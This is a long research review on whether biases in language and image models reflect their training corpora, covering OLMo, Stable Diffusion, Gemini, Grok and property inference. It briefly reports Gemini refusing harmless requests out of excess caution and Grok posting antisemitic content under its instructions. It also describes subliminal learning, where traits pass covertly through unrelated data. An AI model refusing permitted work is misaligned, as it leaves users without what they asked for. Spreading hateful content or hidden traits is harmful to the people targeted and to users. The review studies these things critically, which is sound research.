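The most extensive comparison for a language model is *How Far Can Bias Go?* by Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024). For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved up to 100,000 Dolma documents and counted the female and male words, such as "she" and "uncle", in sentences that named the occupation.

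They then had OLMo 7B, a base model trained on 2.46 trillion tokens of Dolma, continue 23 openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber". They also tested two post-trained versions. The SFT version was trained on example instructions and replies, and the Instruct version was also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They collected 50 responses for every combination of occupation, prompt and sampling setting, over 3 million in total. They counted a response as female or male only if all its gendered words were of that gender.

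Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones in Dolma. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. The averages were as follows:

| | Distance from an even split | Change in women's share from Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 25 points | |
| OLMo 7B (base) | 35 points | −8.52 points |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 21 points | +10.53 points |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 25 points | +27.12 points |

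Thaler and colleagues write that the base model amplifies gender bias and also that it "de-amplifies women". Both phrases refer to the same fall of 8.52 points. Women were already in the minority for most occupations, so a lower share for women usually means a more uneven split, though for "homemaker" it would have meant a more even one. The paper also confusingly describes negative values of its formula as a de-amplification of bias, which taken literally would make the base model less biased than Dolma.

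Across occupations, women's share in the base model's responses correlated strongly with their share in Dolma, whatever the prompt or sampling setting. This correlation does not rule out amplification. If women's share in a model's responses were exactly 10 percentage points lower than in its corpus for every occupation, the two shares would correlate perfectly, but the model would still amplify the bias in most occupations.

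For the two post-trained models, the correlation was moderate to low. The Instruct model's responses were on average as far from an even split as Dolma was, so the distance formula shows no average amplification, but they mostly leaned in the opposite direction. In architecture and engineering, women's share was about 19% in Dolma and about 70% in the Instruct model's responses. In construction, women's share rose by only 10 points and stayed far below half, so part of the stereotype about men's jobs remained.

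The post-training data does not obviously explain this reversal. In the examples of instructions and replies, 61% of the gendered associations were male. In the preference data, both the preferred and the rejected answers were skewed towards men, though the preferred ones were less so (an imbalance of 12.8% against 20.4%). Thaler and colleagues suggest that this contrast taught the model to mention women more. That is plausible, because preference training rewards the difference between two answers and could lead a model to mention women more often than men.

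A newer study, *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), found a similar shift when successive versions of OLMo 3 wrote stories about people with a given occupation and education. Each stage of post-training raised the odds that the model would make the person a woman. Compared with the US workforce, the model over-represented women except in heavily male occupations. The instruction examples contained 7.7% more female words than male ones, but the researchers consider this surplus too small to explain the effect.

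### How the filter and the prompts affect the result

Thaler and colleagues used slightly different measures for the corpus and the responses. In Dolma they counted words within a sentence, while in the responses they counted whole texts and excluded any that mentioned both genders. This exclusion can produce apparent amplification by itself. Suppose 30% of the gendered words in a corpus are female, and a model reproduces that share exactly in responses that each contain two independently chosen gendered words. Both words are female in 9% of responses and male in 49%. Once the mixed responses are excluded, women's share is 9/58, or about 16%, so the model appears to have lowered it by 14 points.

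The real effect is probably much smaller, because several pronouns in a text often refer to the same person. But the effect would still arise whenever a story about a plumber mentions his wife. The reported fall was only 8.52 points, so the comparison is worth repeating with one counting rule for both sides.

The filter also removes responses without gendered words. If a model wrote "they" in 45 of 50 responses about nurses and "she" in the other five, the study would record nurses as 100% female, even though most of the responses users saw would not specify a gender.

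Counting gendered words in the same sentence as an occupation has a different weakness, since the gendered word may refer to someone else, as in "he went to the doctor". Several of the 220 occupation words, including "model", "driver" and "conductor", also have other meanings.

Finally, the base model and the post-trained models received different prompts. The base model continued unfinished sentences, because it could not answer questions coherently. The post-trained models responded to requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber". Part of the 36-point gap between the base model and the Instruct model may come from this difference in wording, since wording had a large effect in Döll and colleagues' tests. Thaler and colleagues found that prompt type had little effect within each model, but no model received both unfinished sentences and requests. The OLMo 3 study makes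 it more likely that post-training accounts for part of the gap.

### Raw counts and rates

Women's share of raw mentions, the measure used for Dolma, combines how often a text mentions women at all with which occupations it links them to. Counts by Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, make it possible to separate the two. They searched four corpora for sentences with "he", "she" or their other forms, and noted how many of these sentences also named an occupation that is stereotypically male or female. These are the figures for the stereotypically female occupations, with the last column calculated from their counts:

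| Corpus | Share of "he" sentences that name one | Share of "she" sentences that name one | Women's share of the mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BooksCorpus | 0.24% | 0.28% | 46% |
| One Billion Word Benchmark | 1.52% | 2.28% | 31% |
| WebText (partial release) | 1.13% | 1.74% | 33% |
| Wikipedia | 3.39% | 3.39% | 23% |

Even the stereotypically female occupations lean male in all four corpora by raw mentions. By rate, which adjusts for the greater number of sentences about men, they lean female in three corpora and neither way in Wikipedia. The figure of 28 out of 220 occupations in Dolma is therefore partly due to web text mentioning men more often. PMI makes the same adjustment and would probably have put many more occupations on the female side.

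The results also depend on the corpus. Sentences with "he" outnumber those with "she" by about 1.4 to one in BooksCorpus, which is largely fiction, and by more than three to one in the other corpora. In BooksCorpus, both men and women appear more often with stereotypically male occupations than with stereotypically female ones. In Wikipedia, men appear about equally often with both kinds, while women appear much more often with stereotypically female occupations.

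Tan and Celis then tested whether models trained on these corpora associated men's names with stereotypically male occupations and women's names with stereotypically female ones. The effect size was 0.10 for GPT, trained on BooksCorpus, and 0.27 and 0.43 for two sizes of GPT-2, trained on WebText. It was 0.98 and 0.67 for two sizes of BERT, trained on Wikipedia and BooksCorpus. They take this as evidence that bias tends to pass from corpus to model.

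The evidence is thin. The corpora were ranked by how often gendered pronouns appeared with occupations of any kind, so Wikipedia ranked as "the most gendered corpus" even though its sentences with "he" and those with "she" named female occupations at the same rate. The models also differed in design. ELMo scored −0.27, although its corpus, the One Billion Word Benchmark, had a clear stereotyped pattern.

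Sometimes the counting rule makes little difference. *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (Bhatt, Dev and colleagues, 2022) examines stereotypes about Indian regions and religions. Six annotators from different parts of India judged whether pairs such as "Bengali" and "poet" were widely held stereotypes in society. The researchers then searched Wikipedia and IndicCorp-en, a collection of 54 million sentences from Indian news and magazines. The more annotators called a pair a stereotype, the more often its words appeared in the same sentence. The trend was similar when they used a form of PMI, and when they counted only words within two places of each other.

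When Bhatt and colleagues used a list of traits from a 1977 survey of students in Bombay, a single very common pair about religion reversed the trend in IndicCorp-en. Their own list favours that corpus, because they kept only pairs whose terms already occurred together in it.

Two models that fill in blanks, mBERT and MuRIL, showed nearly the same pattern. The more annotators had called a pair a stereotype, the more likely the models were to include the word in their top five predictions, with one slight exception for mBERT. MuRIL, which was trained on more Indian text, reproduced more of the stereotypes than mBERT.

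As with the embedding tests, this agreement is not in itself evidence of prejudice. For example, five annotators marked the pairing of "Jain" and "vegetarian" as a stereotype, but vegetarianism is part of Jain religious practice, and an accurate article may well mention it.

### Captions that mention the unexpected

A model learns to imitate its training data, so it is odd for it to exaggerate their biases. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) investigated this with Stable Diffusion in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 pictures with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared these with 500 training images per occupation whose captions named the occupation, using an automatic classifier to label the faces female or male. By the distance formula, Stable Diffusion amplified gender bias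 by 12.57 points on average.

The training captions differ from the prompts, which never stated a person's gender. People who write captions tend to state gender when it is unexpected. Among training images of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women stated the gender, compared with 30% of those for men.

Suppose that 30 of 100 pictures of mechanics show women. At those rates, the captions would leave out gender for about 10 of the women and 49 of the men, so only 16% of the pictures with such captions would show women. A model that draws women 20% of the time when asked for "a mechanic" would then show fewer women than the whole collection does, but more than the pictures whose captions resemble the request. Something similar happened with engineers. Women made up 25% of the training images but only 10% of the generated ones, the same share as in the training images whose captions did not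 state a gender.

Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training captions that were closer to the prompts:

| Captions compared with the prompts | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions that do not state a gender | 8.66 points |
| Captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 points |
| The captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 points |

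Similar wording also helps when a word has several meanings. The captions for "president" included mentions of heads of companies and of a basketball team's operations, while in the model's outputs the word meant the leader of a country.

The last row slightly overstates how faithful the model is to its training data, because more than half the captions state a gender. The model follows those captions and matches the gender in the training image 98% of the time. For captions that don't state a gender, amplification was 2.05 points, which is still low.

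Some of the gap remains unexplained. With the prompt "A portrait photo of", amplification was still 8.72 points after both restrictions. Stable Diffusion processes prompts with part of another model, CLIP, whose training data are not public, so some of the bias may come from CLIP. The researchers also used CLIP to classify gender.

This is good evidence that much of the apparent amplification comes from comparing unlike texts. But few people write prompts that resemble captions, and someone who types "an engineer" still receives pictures with far fewer women than the training images of engineers contain. The same mismatch could affect comparisons of text. The text around a sentence in Dolma usually makes a person's gender clear, whereas "The plumber works" has no surrounding text, and Thaler and colleagues did not match their prompts to similar passages.

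### Diseases in text, in models and in patients

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, compared the links between diseases and demographic groups in a corpus, in models trained on it and in the real world. Their corpus was The Pile, 825 gigabytes of English text, and their main models were Pythia and Mamba, two families trained only on it. They counted how often words for 89 diseases appeared within 250 tokens of words for six racial or ethnic groups and three genders. They also used ten templates to write sentences such as "Diabetes patients are usually Hispanic in America", and measured the probability the models assigned to them. For 15 of the diseases, they also had figures from a US health survey.

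The corpus and the models often disagreed. In The Pile, white people ranked first for 87 of the 89 diseases. The models mostly put either white or black people first, and their agreement with the corpus on the top group was "generally poor". The models almost always ranked Hispanic people second from last, while in the corpus Indigenous people held that place for 86 diseases. Pacific Islanders ranked last in both. For gender, the rankings of larger models followed the corpus less closely. The paper's introduction overstates these results when it says that differences in the corpus align with the models' probabilities "irrespective of model size".

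Chen and colleagues compared whole rankings using Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two rankings put pairs of groups in the same order. It is 1 if every pair agrees and −1 if every pair is reversed. Tau between the models' rankings and real prevalence was near zero at every model size. The models usually matched The Pile better than they matched the survey, especially on gender.

The paper concludes that the models lack grounding in medical reality. That may well be true, but it compares survey rates, given as cases per 10,000 people in each group, with total counts from the corpus. In a town with 60,000 white and 1,000 Indigenous residents, a disease that affects 5% of the first group and 8% of the second would have 3,000 white patients and 80 Indigenous ones. A newspaper that mentioned every patient once would mention white patients more often, even though a survey would show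 a higher rate among Indigenous people, and both would be accurate. The templates have the same problem, since "patients are usually white" is a statement about totals.

Phrases such as "white blood cells" also inflate the count for "white". The researchers tried to exclude them but found this too slow for a corpus of that size. Medical text must contain a great many of these phrases, so an unknown part of white people's lead comes from text that isn't about white people.

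Chen and colleagues also tested models whose corpora are not fully known. When the templates were in English, every post-trained version of the largest Llama 2 model favoured women over men more than the base model did, much like the post-trained OLMo models. Llama and Mistral models tended to favour women in Chinese and men in French. A count of English text could therefore match such a model's outputs in one language and contradict them in another.

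### Why agreement remains a correlation

A base model has learned about nurses and plumbers only from its corpus, so if its outputs agree with the counts, the corpus as a whole is a likely source of the association. The agreement does not show which sentences are responsible. Text that links nurses with women in one sentence also tends to link them through midwives, uniforms and first names, and these patterns vary together across occupations. Some of the text responsible may not contain the words counted, as Brunet and colleagues found. The correlation that Yahia and colleagues found between PMI and a model's preferences doesn't identify the responsible text either.

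Outputs can agree with a source that the model did not learn from. The closed models' pronouns followed the US labour statistics, although the models presumably did not learn pronouns from employment tables. Most large collections of English text would probably show more women among nurses than among plumbers, so OLMo's outputs would probably correlate with many corpora that it was not trained on. It would be useful to check whether the outputs match Dolma better than they match those other corpora.

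Researchers can also compare many models. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues examined 131 versions of CLIP trained on 26 datasets and found that the choice of data predicted the models' bias (*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*). This is better evidence than a correlation across occupations within one model, though datasets also differ in size, quality and subject matter.

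An experiment can remove that doubt by changing only the association. Biderman and colleagues did this by swapping pronouns late in training. *From n-gram to Attention* (2025) added known amounts of bias to the training data of several kinds of language model, and found that the models amplified some biases, such as those about sexual orientation, more than others. Because the researchers controlled what they added, they did not have to guess which sentences to count.

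Disagreement between a model and its corpus is no easier to interpret than agreement. The Instruct model described most engineers as women, although women were about a fifth of the engineers in its pretraining corpus, so someone who saw only its answers would have misjudged the corpus.

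## Inferring the training data of a closed model

Anyone who draws a wrong conclusion about OLMo's training data from its answers can find the mistake by searching Dolma, the corpus it was trained on. The developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep their corpora secret, so outsiders who get a biased answer from one of these chatbots can only infer from it what the training text contained. How much they can infer depends on what else could have produced the same answer.

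### What one output can show

Suppose a closed chatbot writes "she" for a nurse whose gender the user left open. One hypothesis, H, is that its corpus contained enough prejudice about nurses to affect the model. The alternative, R, covers all the rival explanations. By Bayes' rule, the probability of H after seeing the output is

P(H | output) = P(output | H) P(H) / [ P(output | H) P(H) + P(output | R) P(R) ]

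Suppose someone initially considers H and R equally likely, and expects the chatbot to write "she" with a probability of 0.9 under H and 0.6 under R. The probability under R is high because most nurses are women, so a model trained on accurate text would also often write "she". Seeing "she" raises the probability of H from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. If the probability of "she" under R were only 0.1, the probability of H would rise to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%.

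The output is equally probable under a prejudiced corpus in both cases, but its probability under the rival explanations differs. Dividing the probability under a prejudiced corpus by the probability under the rivals gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in the first case and 9 in the second. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so someone who started with odds of 1 to 9 would reach only even odds with the stronger evidence.

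Asking a closed model the same question a hundred times adds little evidence about its training data. It measures precisely how often the model writes "she", but a model trained on accurate text could write it just as often. A different question would help more if the rival explanations predict different answers to it.

A person can also easily set the likelihood under R too low by forgetting a rival explanation. Suppose the person who chose 0.1 then learns that the company may have given the chatbot instructions that would produce the output with a probability of 0.9. If they give this explanation half the weight within R, the likelihood under R becomes 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, and the probability of H falls from 90% to 64%.

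### Biases added after pretraining

Companies have occasionally explained publicly what caused an embarrassing output. In February 2024, Google switched off the Gemini app's ability to draw people, three weeks after introducing it. Users had received historically inaccurate pictures, including black Nazis. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the app to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

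Google's explanation that a setting caused the pictures of black Nazis is far more likely than one involving the training data, even though a company has an obvious interest in blaming something it can change. No ordinary collection of captioned images contains many such pictures. Google was apparently trying to prevent pictures with too little variety, so anyone who inferred the training data from these pictures would have got the direction of its bias wrong.

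The case of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, is harder to judge. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". According to the xAI statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July reactivated a set of old instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. The fact-checking site BOOM quotes xAI as saying the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

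xAI also reported experiments to find the instructions responsible, in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (Willison (2025) suspected that it was about "Mecha-Hitler"). It blamed three. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together, xAI concluded, they led Grok to go along with hate speech already present in a thread.

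The timing supports this account. If the model stayed the same overnight, as xAI maintained, its training data cannot explain the change in its behaviour. But none of the three instructions mentions Jews or Hitler, so the model must have got that content from its training text or from users' posts. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) concluded that Grok's training, its instructions and the material it gathers had probably all contributed. It also pointed to a different instruction, added by xAI days earlier, that told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. The news site The Decoder doubted xAI's explanation and noted how little the company discloses about Grok's training data.

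Grok's posts are good evidence that the model could produce antisemitic text, but weak evidence that its training data contained more antisemitism than other companies' data. Nearly any large collection of web text contains some antisemitism, and a competitor's model given the same instructions might have behaved similarly. Nobody outside the companies could compare the models under the same conditions.

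A week later, xAI described another source of bad answers in a statement that Willison (2025) also reproduced. When users asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the meme about "MechaHitler". The text behind that answer came from the search, so it need not have been in the training corpus.

OpenAI has given no such account of the patterns in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, so Fulgu and Capraro (2024) had to infer the cause themselves. They wrote 20 pairs of sentences in the style of a schoolchild, spelling mistakes included. In most pairs one sentence contained a feminine stereotype and the other a masculine one, such as starting gymnastics or starting hockey. They asked three OpenAI models to imagine the writer of each sentence and give a name, an age and a gender, and repeated this ten times per sentence. A score of 0 means that a model always gave the stereotypical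 gender, and 1 that it always gave the opposite one:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine sentences | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.027 |
| Masculine sentences | 0.535 | 0.312 | 0.250 |

GPT-3.5 attributed "My favorit color is blue!" to a girl every time. When a child had drawn a self-portrait of a boy with blond curls, the model still named a girl as the writer in nine cases out of ten. When asked about these nine answers, it cited diversity for five.

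Fulgu and Capraro then asked GPT-4 whether various acts would be acceptable to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Abusing a woman scored 1 and abusing a man 4.2. Torture scored 4.25 for a woman and 4.74 for a man, not a significant difference. In a longer scenario about disarming a bomb, violence by a man against a woman scored 1.75, while violence by a woman against a man scored 6.40. Yet when they asked GPT-4 to rank such acts directly, it treated men and women alike.

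They attribute these results to post-training that encouraged inclusivity towards women and paid less attention to men. If the model had learned from its corpus to protect women, they argue, it should have objected more to torturing women too. They add that base models tend to be less inclusive, and that few people judge harassment to be worse than killing. But they did not test a base model, and a model's own remarks about diversity are poor evidence of what caused its behavior.

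Their results also have other possible explanations. GPT-3.5 chose a girl for about 74% of all sentences. A model that ignored stereotypes and chose girls 74% of the time would score 0.26 on the feminine sentences and 0.74 on the masculine ones, so part of the gap could come from a general tendency to choose girls. The contrast between abuse and torture might still come from the corpus, since text about abuse probably concerns women more often than text about torture does, and much of it condemns the abuse.

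Open models give better evidence that post-training can change a model's biases. OLMo 3 wrote about women more often after post-training, although open models' preference for stereotyped sentences mostly survives it. The OLMo 3 result makes it plausible that OpenAI's post-training had a similar effect, but does not show that it did.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A bias can also come from training data in which no reader would find it. Developers often train one model on text that another model wrote. Alex Cloud and colleagues found that the second model can pick up traits of the first, even if the text has nothing to do with those traits. They called this subliminal learning.

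*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines how subliminal learning works. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves, for example, wolves, and the teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything else. A "student", which is the same model without that prompt, trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with a baseline of 8.9%.

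The effect was fragile. The same student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers when the researchers left out the standard system prompt used in its training. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter.

More recently, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found the effect in a small Pythia model without an adapter. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must start from the same random weights, but Tang and colleagues found some transfer between models that differed in their starting weights, corpus, size or design.

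Students picked up the teacher's preference for an animal much more weakly when the two models differed. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of the students came to favour the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had read their corpus in a different order, the share was 19% and the median increase was 0.8 points.

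Part of the signal is in how often each number occurs. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, the Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect. The larger OLMo models acquired only 5% to 36%.

In these experiments, models passed on preferences for things like animals, trees and colours. It is unknown whether a stereotype about nurses would pass between two commercial models in the same way, so subliminal learning deserves little weight as an explanation for any particular chatbot's bias. But it does show that training data can cause a trait without expressing it. If a model became sexist by learning from a sexist model's lists of numbers, its sexism would come from training data that contained no prejudiced sentence.

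### Missing female animals

A recent study of stories about talking animals shows how hard it is to choose between such explanations. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, gave six models the beginning of a story in which an animal says "I must go to the river" and then arrives. They varied the animal, the destination and the temperature, and asked for an ending of up to three sentences. The opening did not reveal the animal's gender. They collected 23,800 responses and used the pronouns to classify the animal:

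| | Female | Male | Neutral or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |
| All six models | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| OLMo 3 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |

The human writers were 1,327 people, recruited largely from readers of the online magazine *The Pudding*, who completed a nearly identical story. Walsh had also studied 300 popular children's books with journalists from the magazine. *'Virtually Absent'* (Nield, 2026) reports that male animals appeared about twice as often as female ones in those books. The ratio was about three to one in the human writers' stories and nearly 19 to one in the models' stories.

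The comparison slightly overstates the gap between the models and people, because all the human stories were set at a river. In the models' river stories, 31.6% of the animals were male and 2.8% female, a ratio of about 11 to one. Even in those stories, the models wrote about female animals roughly a fifth as often as people did.

In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh hypothesizes that the companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases, and have nearly erased female animals in the process. The paper calls this speculation. It says post-training probably plays a role, because models differ widely, even two from OpenAI, but adds that differences in pretraining data or model design "cannot be ruled out".

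Neutral wording alone does not explain the figures. If the models had replaced "he" and "she" equally often, the remaining animals should have kept the human ratio of about three to one. About 9% of the animals in the river stories would then have been female, instead of 2.8%. GPT-5.1 is a particular problem for this explanation, because it used neutral wording less often than people did and still made only 1.8% of its animals female. Neutral wording could be the cause only if the models used it mainly in place of "she".

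Another possible cause is that post-training makes a model's most common answers even more common, which could turn a moderate majority of male animals into a very large one. The training data may also contain a larger share of male animals than the children's books do. The books and the human writers show what people write, but nobody knows how closely either resembles the models' training data.

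Researchers could test the hypothesis directly on OLMo 3. Its developer publishes the base model and the later versions, so researchers could give each version the same stories and see at which stage the neutral wording appears and the female animals disappear. For the other five models, as Walsh puts it, "we can only poke at them from the outside".

### Estimating a hidden proportion

Privacy researchers have developed more rigorous ways to learn about secret training data. Property inference estimates what proportion of the records in a dataset have some property. A hospital that trains a chatbot on its records, for example, may not want outsiders to find out what proportion of its patients have HIV.

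Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, made datasets of 6,500 conversations between patients and doctors in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female. They fine-tuned models on these datasets and tested two methods for recovering the percentage.

In the simpler method, the researchers gave the model openings such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", collected 2,000 continuations of each, and counted how many of the imagined patients were female. People do the same thing less systematically when they judge a corpus by a chatbot's answers.

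The other method compares the model with "shadow models", which the investigator trains on known data. Huang and colleagues trained five or six shadow models at each of seven proportions, from 20% to 80% female. They recorded how often each model used certain words, such as "his" or "ovaries", and trained another program to estimate the proportion from those frequencies. Then they applied this program to the model under investigation.

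They also varied the fine-tuning. Some models learned to predict the whole conversation and others only the doctor's replies. These are the average errors for the Llama-1 model, in percentage points:

| Female patients in the data | Whole conversation, counting | Whole conversation, shadow models | Replies only, counting | Replies only, shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 | 3.4 | 36.5 | 11.4 |
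| 50% | 2.6 | 0.0 | 15.5 | 7.3 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 6.6 | 1.5 | 6.9 |

Counting worked very well for models that had learned to predict whole conversations, but it failed for models that had learned only the replies. On data that was 30% female, the estimate was off by 36.5 points, which puts it at about 66%. Before any fine-tuning, 64.2% of the patients that Llama-1 generated were female. The outputs apparently still reflected its pretraining, and the estimate for the 70% dataset was accurate largely because 70% happens to be close to 64.2%.

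A chatbot's answers can be a misleading guide to its training corpus, because the answers may accurately reflect one stage of training and reveal almost nothing about the stage being studied.

Shadow models reduced the error on the 30% dataset to 11.4 points, but the investigator has to know which base model the developers started from, how they fine-tuned it and how large the dataset was. The investigator also needs similar data that differs only in the proportion of interest. When Huang and colleagues used Llama-3 for the shadow models and Llama-1 as the target, the error on the 30% dataset rose from about 7 points to about 20 for models trained only on replies.

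Safety training may cause further errors. Childbirth came up in 10.6% of the conversations in another of their datasets, but in only 0.28% of Llama-3's outputs before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, estimates from its outputs were still 4.6 to 7.7 points off. The researchers suspect that safety training had made the model less likely to mention childbirth.

A developer can also hide a proportion on purpose. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) took models already fine-tuned on the medical conversations and trained them further, rewarding whichever gender was under-represented in the outputs until about half of the generated patients were female. For models trained on whole conversations, this raised the average error of the counting method from 3.5 points to between 13.6 and 17.4, depending on the technique. Counting was then no better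 than always guessing 50%, which would give an error of about 13 points.

Shadow models had smaller errors, of 6.9 to 8.2 points, because the extra training had not fully changed the words that accompany each gender. The developers used this technique for confidentiality, but the researchers acknowledge that it could also conceal demographic biases in training data. Ordinary post-training for balanced answers could conceal them unintentionally. If a chatbot mentions male and female nurses equally often, that is therefore poor evidence that its training data is balanced.

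All of these experiments concern small fine-tuning datasets and properties that are easy to label, such as a patient's gender. To apply shadow models to a commercial chatbot's pretraining corpus, investigators would have to train dozens of models of similar size, which hardly anyone could afford. They would also need a way to label documents as prejudiced, which is much harder than identifying a patient's gender, as the invented texts about nurses show.

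### Proving that a text was in the corpus

A more modest aim is to show that the corpus contained a particular text, such as a racist pamphlet. Membership inference tries to do this by measuring how well the model predicts the text. Models usually predict text from their training data better than other text, so an unusually low loss suggests that the text was in the corpus.

The strength of this kind of sign depends on its false-positive rate, the probability that the test flags a text that was not in the training data. Dividing the share of training texts that a test flags by its false-positive rate gives a likelihood ratio. A test that flags 90% of training texts and 60% of other texts has a ratio of 1.5, the same as "she" in the first nurse example. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore argue that researchers should judge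 these tests by how many training texts they catch at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. Most earlier tests did poorly by this standard.

For a closed commercial model, the false-positive rate may be impossible to establish. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, define it as

false-positive rate = P(the test flags text x | the model was trained without x)

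Directly measuring the effect of a piece of training data would require retraining the model without it many times. Outsiders don't know the rest of the corpus or the exact training procedure, and they could not afford the computation even if they did.

Researchers have tried to get round this by running the test on text that the model cannot have seen, such as articles published after its training ended. But those articles also differ from older ones in content. A model trained before 2023 will do poorly at predicting an article about that year's Chinese balloon over North America because the events are new to it. Older text may then look like training data by comparison, even if the model never trained on it.

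Comparing a published article with its unpublished drafts avoids most of that difference but creates another problem, because other people quote and write about an article once it is public. A model trained on those texts can predict the published version better than the drafts, even if it never trained on the article itself. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that membership tests often flag texts that merely resemble a training example. The tests would be especially likely to make this mistake with a racist pamphlet that repeats common slogans.

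*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that limits the expected share of flagged texts that were not in the training data, which answers part of the criticism. But such guarantees generally depend on comparison texts that are known to be absent from the training data but are otherwise similar to the texts being tested, and these are especially hard to find for a closed model.

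Zhang and colleagues consider three kinds of evidence sound. One is extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce a long passage that it could hardly have produced by chance. The others require preparation before publication. An author can add a hidden statistical pattern to a text, known as a watermark, or insert a "canary", such as a random nine-digit number. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can later check how likely it finds the real number compared with all the numbers that the author could have drawn. If the author chose from N numbers and the test accuses the developer whenever the real one is among the k likeliest, then

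false-positive rate ≤ k / N

With a billion possible numbers and k = 1,000, the rate is at most one in a million. Because the author chose the number at random, they can calculate how often chance alone would produce such a result without knowing anything else about the corpus.

Even a sound proof would establish only that the pamphlet was in the corpus, not that it made the model more prejudiced.

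A single biased answer comes with no such comparison. Huang and colleagues know how their shadow models behave after training on data with 30% or 70% female patients, and someone who plants a canary knows how often a number would rank highly by luck. The 0.6 in the nurse example was invented. To measure it, someone would have to train chatbots on corpora without prejudice about nurses, give them the same post-training and instructions as the closed chatbot, and count how often they write "she".

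## Prompt tests on finished chatbots

Researchers can test how a closed chatbot describes and judges people without knowing what data it was trained on. They send it prompts, as a user would, and compare its answers about different groups. Because they test the finished model, their results include the effects of post-training, unlike results from embeddings and base models.

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so one odd answer proves little. The tester has to change only the group named in the prompt, run both versions repeatedly, and find a difference too large to be due to chance. Such a result proves that a bias is possible, but it does not show how often users encounter it, because the tester chose the prompt.

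Philosophers similarly distinguish explaining how something could happen from explaining how it did. In *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), William Dray gave the example of a baseball player who catches a ball high up on a 20-foot fence. People listening on the radio can't understand how anyone could reach it until they learn that a ladder leads up to a platform on the fence. Dray called this a "how-possibly" explanation. It removes the reason for thinking the catch impossible, without showing that it had to happen. Carl Craver, in *When Mechanistic Models Explain* (2006), applied the term to scientific models. A how-possibly model is a conjecture about what could produce some behaviour, while a how-actually model describes what does produce it.

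Suppose a clinic's chatbot recommends a woman over a man for a nursing job. If the same model links nurses with women in a test, that association explains how gender could have affected the recommendation. To show that it did, someone would have to rule out that she was better qualified, for instance by giving the chatbot the same two applications with the names swapped.

### Associations in models that pass bias tests

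Chatbots now do well when a test asks about stereotypes openly. The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) describes a scene with two people from different groups and asks, for example, which one didn't work hard enough to keep a job. When the text doesn't contain the answer, the correct response is that nobody can tell. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 chose that response 98% of the time.

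They suspected that such questions miss a good deal, and turned the Implicit Association Test into a prompt. It gives the model a shuffled list of words, half from each of two categories, and asks it to write one of two names or group labels after each word. The score adds up two shares and subtracts one:

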